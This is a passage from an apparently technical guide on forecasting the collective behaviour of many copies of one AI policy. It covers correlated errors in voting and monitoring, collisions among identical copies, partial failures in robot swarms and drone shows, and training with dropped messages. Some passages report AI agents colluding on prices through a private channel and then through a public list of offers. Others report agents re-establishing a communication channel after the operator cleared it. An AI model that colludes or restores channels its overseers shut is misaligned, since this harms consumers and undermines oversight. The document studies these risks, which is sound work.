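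For a memory of five encounters, the slope of *F* is at most five times the largest increase in *g*(*d*) from one remembered dismissal to the next. On the late-line curve that increase was 0.181, so the slope is at most 0.904. Because this is below 1, the fitted curve has only one level at which the group can settle.

The uncertainty interval for that ceiling runs from 0.783 to 1.021, so the data don't quite establish that it is below 1. A ceiling above 1 wouldn't prove lock-in, because the actual slope can be much lower. The slope was 0.47 at the normal operating level and peaked at about 0.61 over the range the group could reach. All these figures describe the fitted curve, and the model itself may differ from it.

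Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its answers, might also matter. Magistrali and Shani used 0.7. They calculated that the ceiling would rise to 1.19 at 0.2, the setting De Marzo and colleagues used, but ran no groups at that temperature. De Marzo and colleagues found no significant difference between their curves at 0.1 and 0.5. The two experiments also differ in topic, memory and model, so we can't tell which difference made the response steeper. Full visibility isn't enough by itself, because Llama 3.1 8B did not lock in on the same pair of positions as Gemma, even in fully visible groups.

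A steep slope also makes the forecast less reliable. If the curve is wrong by 0.01, the forecast is wrong by about 0.01/(1 − slope), which is 0.019 at a slope of 0.47 and 0.1 at a slope of 0.9. Baumann and Starnini derived the same amplification for posts spreading through a network, where it is greatest at the point a post takes off.

### Agreement that doesn't come from influence

Copies may agree because they share a *prior*, an opinion the model holds before it receives any messages from its peers. A forecaster who mistakes this agreement for peer influence will expect it to weaken when messages are lost, even though losing messages may make no difference.

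Yang tells the two apart by starting groups at different average opinions and checking where they finish. The final average is (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*, where *m*₀ is the starting average, *p* is the prior and κ is the strength of the prior's pull. If κ = 0, the copies only average their opinions, so a group that starts ten points higher finishes ten points higher, whereas if κ = 1, every group finishes at *p*.

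On debatable topics such as remote work, groups of all four models settled near their starting average. On "the Earth is flat", Claude groups that started at an average of 48 out of 100 finished near 2. Because 2 is close to the end of the scale, Yang also tested facts with answers nearer the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water, which is 71. Qwen groups moved to about 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90. DeepSeek groups stayed near their starting average, even when it was wrong. Yang's groups had at most ten agents in these tests, but the method needs only a few runs from different starting points and would work with larger groups.

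### A checklist for the trial run

Accurate predictions of single decisions don't guarantee an accurate group forecast, because a simulation bases each round on its own earlier predictions. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested this on 9,455 runs published by El and colleagues. Including the neighbours' opinions usually improved both kinds of prediction. But in one set of Llama runs, it improved the predictions of single decisions while raising the error in the group average from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that ignored peers altogether had an error of 0.17.

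1. Fix the forecast before the run. Write down the quantity, the number of rounds, the scoring rule and the largest acceptable error, and base that error on what the deployment can tolerate.
2. Count the decisions behind each part of the curve that the forecast will use. If there are too few, start some calibration groups with the missing histories already in memory. For the late-line alert, using six calibration runs instead of twelve barely changed the typical error on the three main forecasts, while using three roughly doubled it.
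3. Hold out whole conditions, such as a group size, a question or a type of network. Random rounds from runs already used for fitting are too similar to them to be a real test.
4. Compare the forecast with simple baselines that use the same data, such as a constant, the last observed value or a straight line. In Itkin's test on 24 new statements, a Qwen forecast based on just two probabilities, one for each current opinion, had less than a tenth of the squared error of a network model. Both had seen the same three rounds.
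5. Recalibrate when the model, prompt, memory or serving software changes. Do the same for a new network unless the old measurements cover the numbers of contacts its copies will have.
6. Recalibrate when message loss changes too. If a lost message leaves an old entry in memory, the copy responds to older information. If it leaves a gap, the copy remembers fewer than five encounters, and the curve from Magistrali and Shani doesn't cover that case because they excluded decisions made before the memory was full.

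## Check for copies that make the same choice at the same moment

A response function gives the chance that a copy chooses an action, but not whether the copies choose independently. Suppose each of 50 greenhouse copies has a 20% chance of opening its vent each day. If they choose independently, about ten vents open each day. If the choice depends on something they all share, such as the wording of the morning's weather report, all 50 vents open on one day in five and none open on the other four. Both cases average ten open vents a day.

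### Why identical copies can't choose a leader

When two people meet in a narrow corridor, both may step left, then both step right. They soon get past each other because one hesitates a little longer. Copies that run the same deterministic policy from the same starting state don't have even that small difference in timing.

Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that such copies can't choose a leader. The argument, which Aspnes, in *Leader election*, sets out for copies arranged in a ring, goes round by round:

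1. All the copies start in the same state, and each one's position in the network looks the same as every other's.
2. They run the same policy on the same state, so they all send the same messages.
3. Each copy therefore receives the same messages as the others, does the same calculation and ends the round in the same state.
4. The next round also starts with all the copies in the same state, so steps 2 and 3 repeat for as long as the copies run.
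5. If one copy ever declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round.

Taking turns is impossible for the same reason, since it requires one copy to act while the others don't. A second set of lecture notes, also called *Leader Election*, adds that the result holds even when every copy can hear every other, so better communication doesn't help. A message that reaches only some copies might break the tie by accident, but nobody can rely on that.

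Two copies can break the tie by each tossing a coin in every round until the results differ. The chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is about 0.1%. Aspnes points out that no fixed number of rounds can guarantee a single leader, because the coins might match every time.

Unique numbers are a more reliable solution, because the copies can agree in advance that the one with the highest number leads. The numbers have to come from outside the policy, for example from the program that starts the copies. If a partition splits the population, each side will follow the highest number it can find, so there will be two leaders unless a leader also needs the support of a majority of all the copies.

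### What language-model copies do in the same position

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so Angluin's proof doesn't strictly apply to them. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) tested how much the randomness helps. Two copies had to collect eight balls in ten steps without exchanging messages, and a copy got a ball only if the other hadn't picked the same one. With the randomness turned off, the copies never finished. After each collision, both changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

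Naming one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels didn't assign balls to either copy. Increasing the randomness led the copies to make different choices on some steps, but it made them worse at a second task in which both had to pick the same ball. Asking each copy to predict the other's choice helped them divide the balls, although only about 30% of the predictions were right. Over 90% were right when the copies had to pick the same ball, which was the task where they needed predictions least.

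In the most reliable method, each copy worked out from the scene whether the team should split up or stay together, then used its label to find its own part. Across three settings, this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% when copies predicted each other.

Random choice alone becomes less likely to keep copies on different targets as the number of copies grows. Yuan and colleagues prove that copies drawing from the same probabilities are most likely to pick different targets when every target is equally likely. Even then, two copies choosing among eight balls pick different ones only 87.5% of the time, and ten copies choosing among ten targets all pick different ones about once in 2,750 attempts.

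Larger groups show the same tendency in more open-ended tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, each agent in a group was told to create something impressive, and over half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

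An operator could probably have predicted the clash over branch names by giving one copy the starting prompt 100 times and counting how often it chose each name. If one name comes up 60 times, about 18 of 30 copies will choose it. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. The riskiest moment for copies of one policy is therefore the start, or a restart after a failure, when their histories are most alike.

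### When many copies want the same slot

In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

A simple formula shows how this kind of jam arises. Suppose *n* copies share a channel that is divided into time slots, and a request gets through only if no other copy makes one in the same slot. If each copy independently tries with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one does is

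*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

Any one of the *n* copies can succeed, but only if it tries, which has probability *p*, and the other *n* − 1 do not.

| Chance that each of 50 copies tries | Chance that a slot succeeds | Average slots per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/200 | 20% | 5 |
| 1/50 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1/10 | 2.9% | 35 |
| 1/5 | 0.02% | 5,600 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

The best value of *p* is 1/*n*, which gives about a 37% chance of success in large populations. A policy that works well in a small test can therefore fail badly in a larger one. For example, *p* = 1/5 is best for five copies, and 41% of slots succeed, but the same value blocks the channel almost completely when there are 50 copies.

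Copies often don't know how many others are competing, but they can adjust to the collisions they see. *Ethernet*, by Metcalfe and Boggs, describes computers that share one cable by adjusting to collisions, without central control. Senders commonly double their average waiting time after every collision. A copy that tries more often after a failure, as Anthropic's agents did, makes the congestion worse.

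Random delays also help when a clock would make all the copies act at once. A shared clock is useful for making every copy pause at 02:00, but harmful if 1,000 copies all start a backup then. If each copy waits a random time of up to an hour, one backup starts every 3.6 seconds on average.

The random delays must differ between copies. Copies started from the same saved snapshot may share a random seed, and would then all wait for the same length of time. Asking a language model to pick a random number is also risky, since copies with the same prompt tend to favour the same answers. It is safer to have ordinary code draw the number, using a different seed for each copy.

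If every copy has a unique number from 1 to 50, the slots can run in rounds of 50, with copy 17 using only the seventeenth slot of each round. This prevents collisions but wastes the slots of idle or crashed copies.

### How many independent votes the copies provide

Operators sometimes ask several copies the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose 11 copies each misread a warning label 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more misread the same label is only 0.03%. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

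Real copies are somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the copies always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *n* copies with error rate *p* as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With *m* independent voters it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

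*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For 100 copies with a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. A thousand copies would still count as about two, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The effective number measures how much the share of votes varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. In both cases below, a single copy errs 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.5, and 11 copies count as 1.8 votes.

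| How the errors fall | How often the majority of 11 is wrong |
|---|---|
| All copies misread 5% of labels and none misread another 45%. On the rest, each copy independently errs 10% of the time. | 5.0% |
| On 18% of labels, each copy independently errs 55% of the time. On the rest, none do. | 11.5% |

In the second case, voting is worse than asking one copy. A copy gets the difficult labels wrong slightly more than half the time, so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With very many copies, the majority would be wrong on all the difficult labels, which are 18% of the total.

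The forecaster can measure all this with one copy, by asking it each of several hundred questions many times. If the copies will vote without seeing each other's answers, ρ is the variance of the error rate across questions divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average error rate. The error rates also show on which questions the most common answer is wrong. If the copies can see earlier votes, their errors may be more alike than this estimate suggests, because they may also follow the majority.

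### Measurements within one model and between models

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured this on 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters, using five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. The correlation between copies of one model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with an average of 0.78. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time. But going from two voters to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

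Most of these models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation, 0.66 compared with 0.81, and gained 2.8 and 7.2 points from voting among 30 copies. In a test on one model, adding randomness made the copies disagree more, but the extra answers were mostly wrong and the vote didn't improve.

Averaging numerical estimates hardly helped either. When copies estimated quantities such as populations and distances, about 87% of the squared error came from a bias that all copies shared on each question, which averaging can't remove.

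A copy's agreement with itself is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to graduate-level science questions that it had answered 50 times each. At least four fifths of the answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Using different models may not solve this problem, because their errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

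In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared newer models on choosing the better of two responses. The tasks differ, so the figures in this table allow only a rough comparison.

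| Voters | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of Qwen3 14B (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 30 copies of Marin 8B (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.64 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.83 |

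Adding the small models gave the last group more independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. A weak judge's mistakes can differ from the other judges' mistakes simply because it makes more of them.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is a small count, but no vote among the models could have produced a correct answer to any of those problems.

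The same issue affects a monitor that checks another copy's work. If two checkers each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, this probability is 1% if their errors are independent and 4.2% if ρ is 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, that would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. In their data, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Anderson's advice to take the monitor from a different family is still reasonable, but the monitor's own accuracy may matter more.

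Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The tester shows each model a statement and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement, so it gives the minimum number of shared errors.

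Researchers still disagree about how much of this sameness an operator can remove. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request, and that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied. For an operator with only one policy, giving copies different prompts or evidence is the easiest thing to try. The operator then needs to measure the vote's accuracy again, because more varied answers aren't necessarily better.

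### When sameness helps

Copies of one policy are well suited to *tacit coordination*, in which agents make matching choices without exchanging messages. For example, two friends who lose each other at a fair without phones may both go to the main entrance because each expects the other to think of it. Similarly, if every link between the copies fails, they may all go to the same meeting point or switch to the same backup file.

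*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models. Each copy was told that the other player ran on the same model, but the two couldn't communicate and played only once. The paper scored each game from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 set at the result of the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Most models scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching, but several open models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently.

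The two frontier models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games. But success with one partner may not carry over to a group. When the open models played in teams of two or three with three possible actions, most scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the frontier models in teams because of the cost.

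| What the task requires | Effect of sameness |
|---|---|
| The same choice, such as a meeting point or a file format | Helps, even without messages |
| Different choices, such as separate files or time slots | Causes collisions |
| Independent opinions, such as votes or reviews | Makes agreement look stronger than it is |
| Competition, such as sellers setting prices | Can help the copies and harm everyone else |

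Anthropic's pricing game is an example of the last row. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers.

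Matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also match if competition drove their prices down to cost. To tell the difference, a tester has to check whether prices stay well above cost. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but doesn't give the price levels.

### A shared environment is also a channel

The public list carried information between the agents, although nobody had set it up for that purpose. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident also used a channel that nobody had planned, and Anderson reports that they re-established it after OpenAI cleared it.

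A forecast that assumes "no communication" can be wrong even if every message link is down, because one copy's action can change what another observes. The Dec-POMDP model allows for this. Anything that one copy can change and another can observe is a channel, including files, prices, the length of a queue and a shared computer's response time. The forecaster should list these channels alongside the message links and note how quickly each one carries a change.

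A tester can check whether copies are using such a channel by comparing runs in the usual shared environment with runs in which each copy has a private version that the others' actions don't affect. If the copies still match in their private versions, their sameness comes from the policy and the prompt. If they match only in the shared environment, the copies are getting information through it. In the pricing game, the tester could give each agent a made-up list of offers and see whether its prices follow the list.

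An operator can also use the environment to break ties. For instance, all the copies can try to create a file with the same name on a server that accepts only the first attempt, and the copy that succeeds becomes the leader. This works even if the copies are identical and can't exchange messages, because the server handles their requests one at a time. It fails if a partition splits the copies into two groups with separate servers, since each server will then accept one copy's attempt, producing two leaders.

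## Estimate the harm done by copies that fail in part

A copy that crashes stops working, but it also stops influencing the other copies. A copy with a *partial failure* loses only some of its functions, so the other copies still react to it. For example, a copy that has lost access to its tools may keep claiming jobs from a shared list. Spare copies can replace one that crashes, but they won't take over a job that another copy appears to be doing.

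Swarm robotics, the study of large groups of simple robots that act on what they sense nearby, has dealt with this problem for two decades. Papers often asserted that swarms were robust by default because if one robot breaks, there are plenty of others. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and two colleagues tested that claim, first on paper and then with real robots.

### A table of faults and their effects

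In *failure mode and effect analysis*, engineers list everything that can break and work out how each fault would affect the whole system. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) applies this method to a robot swarm that stays together by radio and surrounds a target, as marine robots might surround an oil spill.

Each robot regularly broadcasts "I am here" and the names of its neighbours. If it loses contact with another robot, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with that robot. If no more than two or three are, it turns round, on the assumption that it is drifting out of the swarm. A robot that can see the target turns round whenever it loses contact with another robot. This difference is enough to move the swarm towards the target.

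Winfield and Nembrini considered six faults, each affecting less than 5% of the robots, and judged how each would affect five group behaviours. The first two behaviours share a column because each fault had the same effect on both.

| Fault | Staying together and keeping a radio network | Moving to the target | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | None | Serious | Serious | Serious |
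| Radio | Minor | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Avoidance sensors | None | None | Minor | Minor |
| Target sensor | None | None | None | None |
| Control software | Minor | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Everything at once | None | None | None | None |

In all the serious entries, a robot that can't move but still sends its messages holds the others back. Total power loss is the worst fault for the robot itself but does the group the least harm, because the others only have to drive around the dead robot.

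Adding robots therefore brings a new risk as well as more capacity. In a rough formula from the same paper, a swarm of *N* robots works with probability (1 − *p*₁)ᴺ − *p*₆ᴺ, where *p*₁ is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and *p*₆ is the chance that it fails completely. The first term is the chance that there are no anchors, and the second is the chance that every robot fails completely. If *p*₁ is 0.1% and *p*₆ is 10%, a swarm is most likely to work with three or four robots. A swarm of 100 works 90% of the time, and a swarm of 1,000 only 37%. The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that one anchor always stops the swarm.

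### The same table for software agents

The method needs no robots and no running system:

1. List what the group has to achieve together.
2. List the functions of one copy, such as reading messages, sending them, using tools and remembering.
3. Suppose that one copy loses a function and keeps the rest. Work out what the other copies would observe and how they would respond.
4. Mark each effect as none, minor or serious, then repeat the exercise with several copies that have the same fault.

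Suppose 20 copies pay refunds to customers. Each copy claims a case on a shared list, pays the refund and marks the case as paid. A claim expires if the copy stops renewing it.

| Fault in one copy | Effect on "each refund is paid once" | Effect on "every refund gets paid" |
|---|---|---|
| Can't pay, but still claims cases | None | Serious: its cases stay claimed and unpaid |
| Can't read new entries, but still pays | Serious: it pays refunds that others have already paid | None |
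| Can't write to the list, but still pays | Serious: others pay the same refunds again | None |
| Stops completely | Minor: one refund goes out twice if the copy stopped before marking it | Minor: one case waits until the claim expires |

The copy that stops completely spoils at most one case, while the others keep causing trouble until someone notices. Making claims expire doesn't help with the fault in the top row, because that copy keeps renewing its claims. A better rule would make a claim expire if the refund hasn't gone out within, say, ten minutes.

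Such a table shows which faults deserve attention, but it contains no probabilities. Estimating them requires deliberately causing faults in a few copies.

### Ten robots that can only move as a group

In 2012, Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, reported an experiment of this kind. Ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots, had to reach an infrared beacon. Each could sense whether the beacon's light fell on it, but not where the light came from. They followed three rules:

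- A robot that comes too close to another turns away.
- A robot that hasn't had to turn away for 2.5 seconds turns towards the centre of the group, which it estimates from the other robots' flashing infrared lights.
- A robot in the beacon's light keeps slightly more distance from the others than a robot in shadow.

The robots at the front block the light, so they are mostly the ones that keep the larger distance. They turn away sooner from the robots behind them, which moves them towards the beacon, and the rest follow because the centre of the group has moved. This doesn't work with fewer than five robots.

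Suppose a robot's motors fail but its lights still flash. The others include it when they estimate the centre, so they keep turning back to it. Similarly, copies that average their values drift towards one that never changes. If a robot loses all power, its lights go out too, and the others leave it behind.

Bjerknes and Winfield ran ten trials for each kind of robot failure. In each trial, they made robots fail and timed how long the swarm took to get clear of them. They call this process *self-repair*, although the failed robots are not repaired.

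| What failed | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Nothing (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One robot, completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots, completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot's motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots' motors only | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

In those six runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two that had failed.

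Winfield (2008), in *Swarm Tolerance to Failure*, described a video of one run in which the swarm pulled free of two robots with dead motors. He took it as a demonstration of very high fault tolerance. But one successful run is weak evidence, because a swarm that fails in 40% of runs still has a 60% chance of succeeding in any single run.

### How many copies have to keep working

To estimate what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a *k-out-of-N* model, in which a group of *N* units works as long as at least *k* of them do. If each unit works with probability *r*, independently of the others, the group works with probability

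*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *r*ⁱ(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *N*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* units are working. Suppose a group of ten needs nine, and *r* is 0.95. All ten work with probability 0.599 and exactly nine with probability 0.315, so the group's reliability is 0.914.

| Reliability of one unit | 10 units, 9 needed | 100 units, 90 needed |
|---|---|---|
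| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Enlarging the group makes success more likely in the top row and less likely in the bottom row. The group needs nine tenths of its units to work, so a group of 100 can tolerate ten failures. On average, about five units fail at a unit reliability of 0.95, and about 15 fail at 0.85. The proportion that fails can be far from the average in a small group, but it stays close to the average in a large one. A large group is therefore almost certain to succeed when unit reliability is above about 0.9 and almost certain to fail when it is below that.

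All this assumes that copies fail independently. If one bad update disables every copy at once, a group of any size is as reliable as a single unit (0.95 or 0.85). Correlated failures therefore make a large group less reliable in the top row and more reliable in the bottom row than independent failures would.

### Why a larger swarm was less reliable

A unit's reliability depends on how long the task takes. If failures come at random, once every *M* hours on average, a unit survives a task of *t* hours with probability *r* = e^(−*t*/*M*). If the task takes longer in a larger group, adding units therefore lowers *r* and can move the group from the top row of the table towards the bottom one.

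This happens in the beacon swarm because a large swarm takes longer to leave a failed robot behind:

1. The area the swarm covers grows with the number of robots, so its width grows with √*N*.
2. Larger swarms move more slowly, at a speed proportional to 1/√*N*.
3. To get clear of a failed robot, the swarm must travel half its width on average. Half the width divided by the speed is proportional to √*N* × √*N*, which is *N*.

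Ten robots needed 879 seconds to get clear of one with dead motors, so Bjerknes and Winfield allowed 87.9 seconds per robot. They took *M* to be eight hours, from failure records of 13 other robots. They also assumed that the swarm needs nine tenths of its robots, since ten robots always recovered from one motor failure but not from two. With these values, the formula gives:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Reliability of one robot over that time | Reliability of the swarm | Swarm reliability if *M* is 24 hours |
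|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 0.74 | practically 0 | 0.63 |

If getting clear took 15 minutes at every size, a swarm of 100 would be over 99.9% reliable. Reliability falls because larger swarms take longer to get clear. With robots that run three times as long between failures, the decline starts at a larger swarm size, but it still happens.

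These figures are too rough to forecast how a real swarm of 100 would perform. Both the nine-tenths requirement and the 87.9 seconds come from swarms of ten, and the times that averaged 879 seconds had a standard deviation of 417 seconds. The model is also pessimistic because it treats every breakdown as the worst kind. But it covers only the time needed to get clear once, and a long mission may require the swarm to get clear many times.

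Bjerknes and Winfield argue that the k-out-of-N approach applies to any swarm whose robots depend on each other. It matters much less for parallel work, where any robot could do the job alone and the others only speed it up. For example, if 20 copies are answering separate customer emails and five fail, the other 15 can still answer them all, but more slowly. The refund team is different because its copies share a list, through which one faulty copy can interfere with the rest.

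### Turning partial failures into complete ones

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need an active defence against faulty members, comparable to an immune system. Timmis and colleagues had begun work on an artificial immune system for robots. Bjerknes and Winfield point to a method that Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo published in 2009, in which working robots detect failed ones and physically remove them. The method was inspired by fireflies that flash in time with each other. But Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that partial failures are hard to detect. For example, a robot with dead motors may go on flashing normally.

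A check should therefore test the function that matters. Neighbours can compare a robot's signals with its actual movement. A team of software agents can check whether a copy has finished any work lately, since a regular "I'm still running" message doesn't show that.

Once a copy or its neighbours detect the fault, the simplest response is to shut the copy down completely. In the beacon trials, the swarm took 387 seconds on average to get clear of one dead robot, compared with 879 seconds for a robot that had lost only its motors. If every robot with failed motors switched off its lights at once, the reliability of a 40-robot swarm would be 0.94 instead of 0.51 under the same model.

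False alarms limit how aggressive such a check can be. Suppose a group of 100 copies needs 90 healthy ones and has 95. A detector that wrongly shuts down one in ten healthy copies leaves about 86, which is too few, so the detector itself makes the group fail.

### What went wrong at large drone shows

Drone light shows fly hundreds of robots close together, and official investigators have documented several accidents. The drones follow paths that the crew loads before take-off, so a faulty drone doesn't attract the others as the e-puck did. But drones that rely on the others following their planned paths on time may have no way to avoid one that is off course or late.

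In London in August 2025, 17 drones in a 700-drone test swarm missed the radio command to start. According to AAIB (2025), a summary of operators' reports by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the crew resent the command, and those 17 started late. Sixteen drones then collided and fell into the safety zone. Radio conditions had seemed good beforehand, and earlier test flights had succeeded.

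Repeating a message works well for a stop order, because stopping late is better than not stopping. Repeating a start order is riskier, because a drone that starts late may fly into a space that another drone now occupies. The operator planned to use an automatic start timer and a larger antenna. A drone could also reject any start command that arrives after the planned time, so that it would miss the show but stay out of the other drones' way.

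A missed upload also contributed to an accident in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, when a falling drone seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a show with 500 drones. About five of them didn't accept the launch data, so the crew restarted the fleet and removed two that still weren't ready. Investigators later learned that the crew had never sent the file with the final flight paths.

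WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news account of the board's later findings, adds that a change to the show's centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The two that missed it may have been the two that the crew removed. The board gave a different probable cause, which was that the pilot had placed the show's centre about five metres off the launch site. This led the software to assign drones to the wrong paths, some of which crossed during take-off. The crew had no independent check that could have caught the error. Comparing the drones' settings with each other would have revealed the two exceptions but not the error that the rest shared.

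After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air would be more dangerous. The remaining drones landed safely.

A fallback that is safe for one drone can be dangerous for a swarm. In Melbourne in July 2023, wind pushed a swarm of 500 drones out of position, and 427 ended up in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), explains that a single drone in trouble could fly back to the launch site. But the drones had no sensors for avoiding each other, so ordering all of them back would probably have caused many collisions.

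The accident also developed too fast for the crew to deal with drones one by one. Fifteen seconds after the first take-off, 45 drones showed errors, and half a minute later another 78 did. The pilot ordered the swarm to hover and tried to bring back the worst cases individually. Then, within 20 seconds, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones.

A table of faults should therefore include a row for the case where every copy uses its fallback at the same moment. This happened on a smaller scale in Sydney in May 2026, when about 89 drones came down during a show. The operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in radio conditions that made the drones' positions unreliable and triggered their automatic failsafes. DroneXL (2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six onto a boardwalk, but nobody was hurt because the organisers had kept spectators back from the water.

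## Train and test the policy with messages removed

Besides adding a fallback rule, such as hovering or flying home, developers can train the policy itself to cope with missing messages. Most research on this uses *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which a team attempts a simulated task many thousands of times and training strengthens the behavior that led to high rewards. Even forecasters who have no say in the training need to know how it was done, because that determines which tests are informative.

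### How a team comes to depend on its messages

The standard approach is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, a second network called the *critic* sees information from all the agents and estimates how much reward the team can still expect. Training uses these estimates to judge each agent's actions. The developer removes the critic before deployment, so each agent then acts only on its own observations and the messages it receives.

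Developers often combine this with *parameter sharing*, which means training several agents with one set of network weights so that they all run the same policy. With 25 agents, each simulation step gives the network 25 experiences to learn from. The agents can still take on different roles, but only if their inputs differ, for example in position or in a role label.

A policy trained with every message delivered can fail when messages are lost. Suppose two robots learn to share a narrow doorway. The one that gets there first sends "going", and the other waits. The rule "go unless you have received 'going'" never causes a collision in training, so training doesn't favour a more careful rule. When a "going" message is lost, the second robot goes too, and the two can collide.

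*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) measured this dependence in a simulated game of chase. A team trained with perfect messages scored 75.9 on average when all messages arrived, but only 1.5 when messages rarely got through except at very short range. A team trained without messages scored 71.2 under the same short-range conditions, so the first team depended on messages that the task hardly required. The second team scored only 5.2 when all messages arrived, presumably because it had never learned to handle them.

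### Deleting messages during training

Kim, Cho and Sung proposed *message dropout* in 2019. The simulator deletes each message with a fixed probability during training, so the policy also learns to act when messages are missing. In the game of chase, a team trained with 20% of messages deleted scored 70.3 when all messages arrived and 68.7 at short range.

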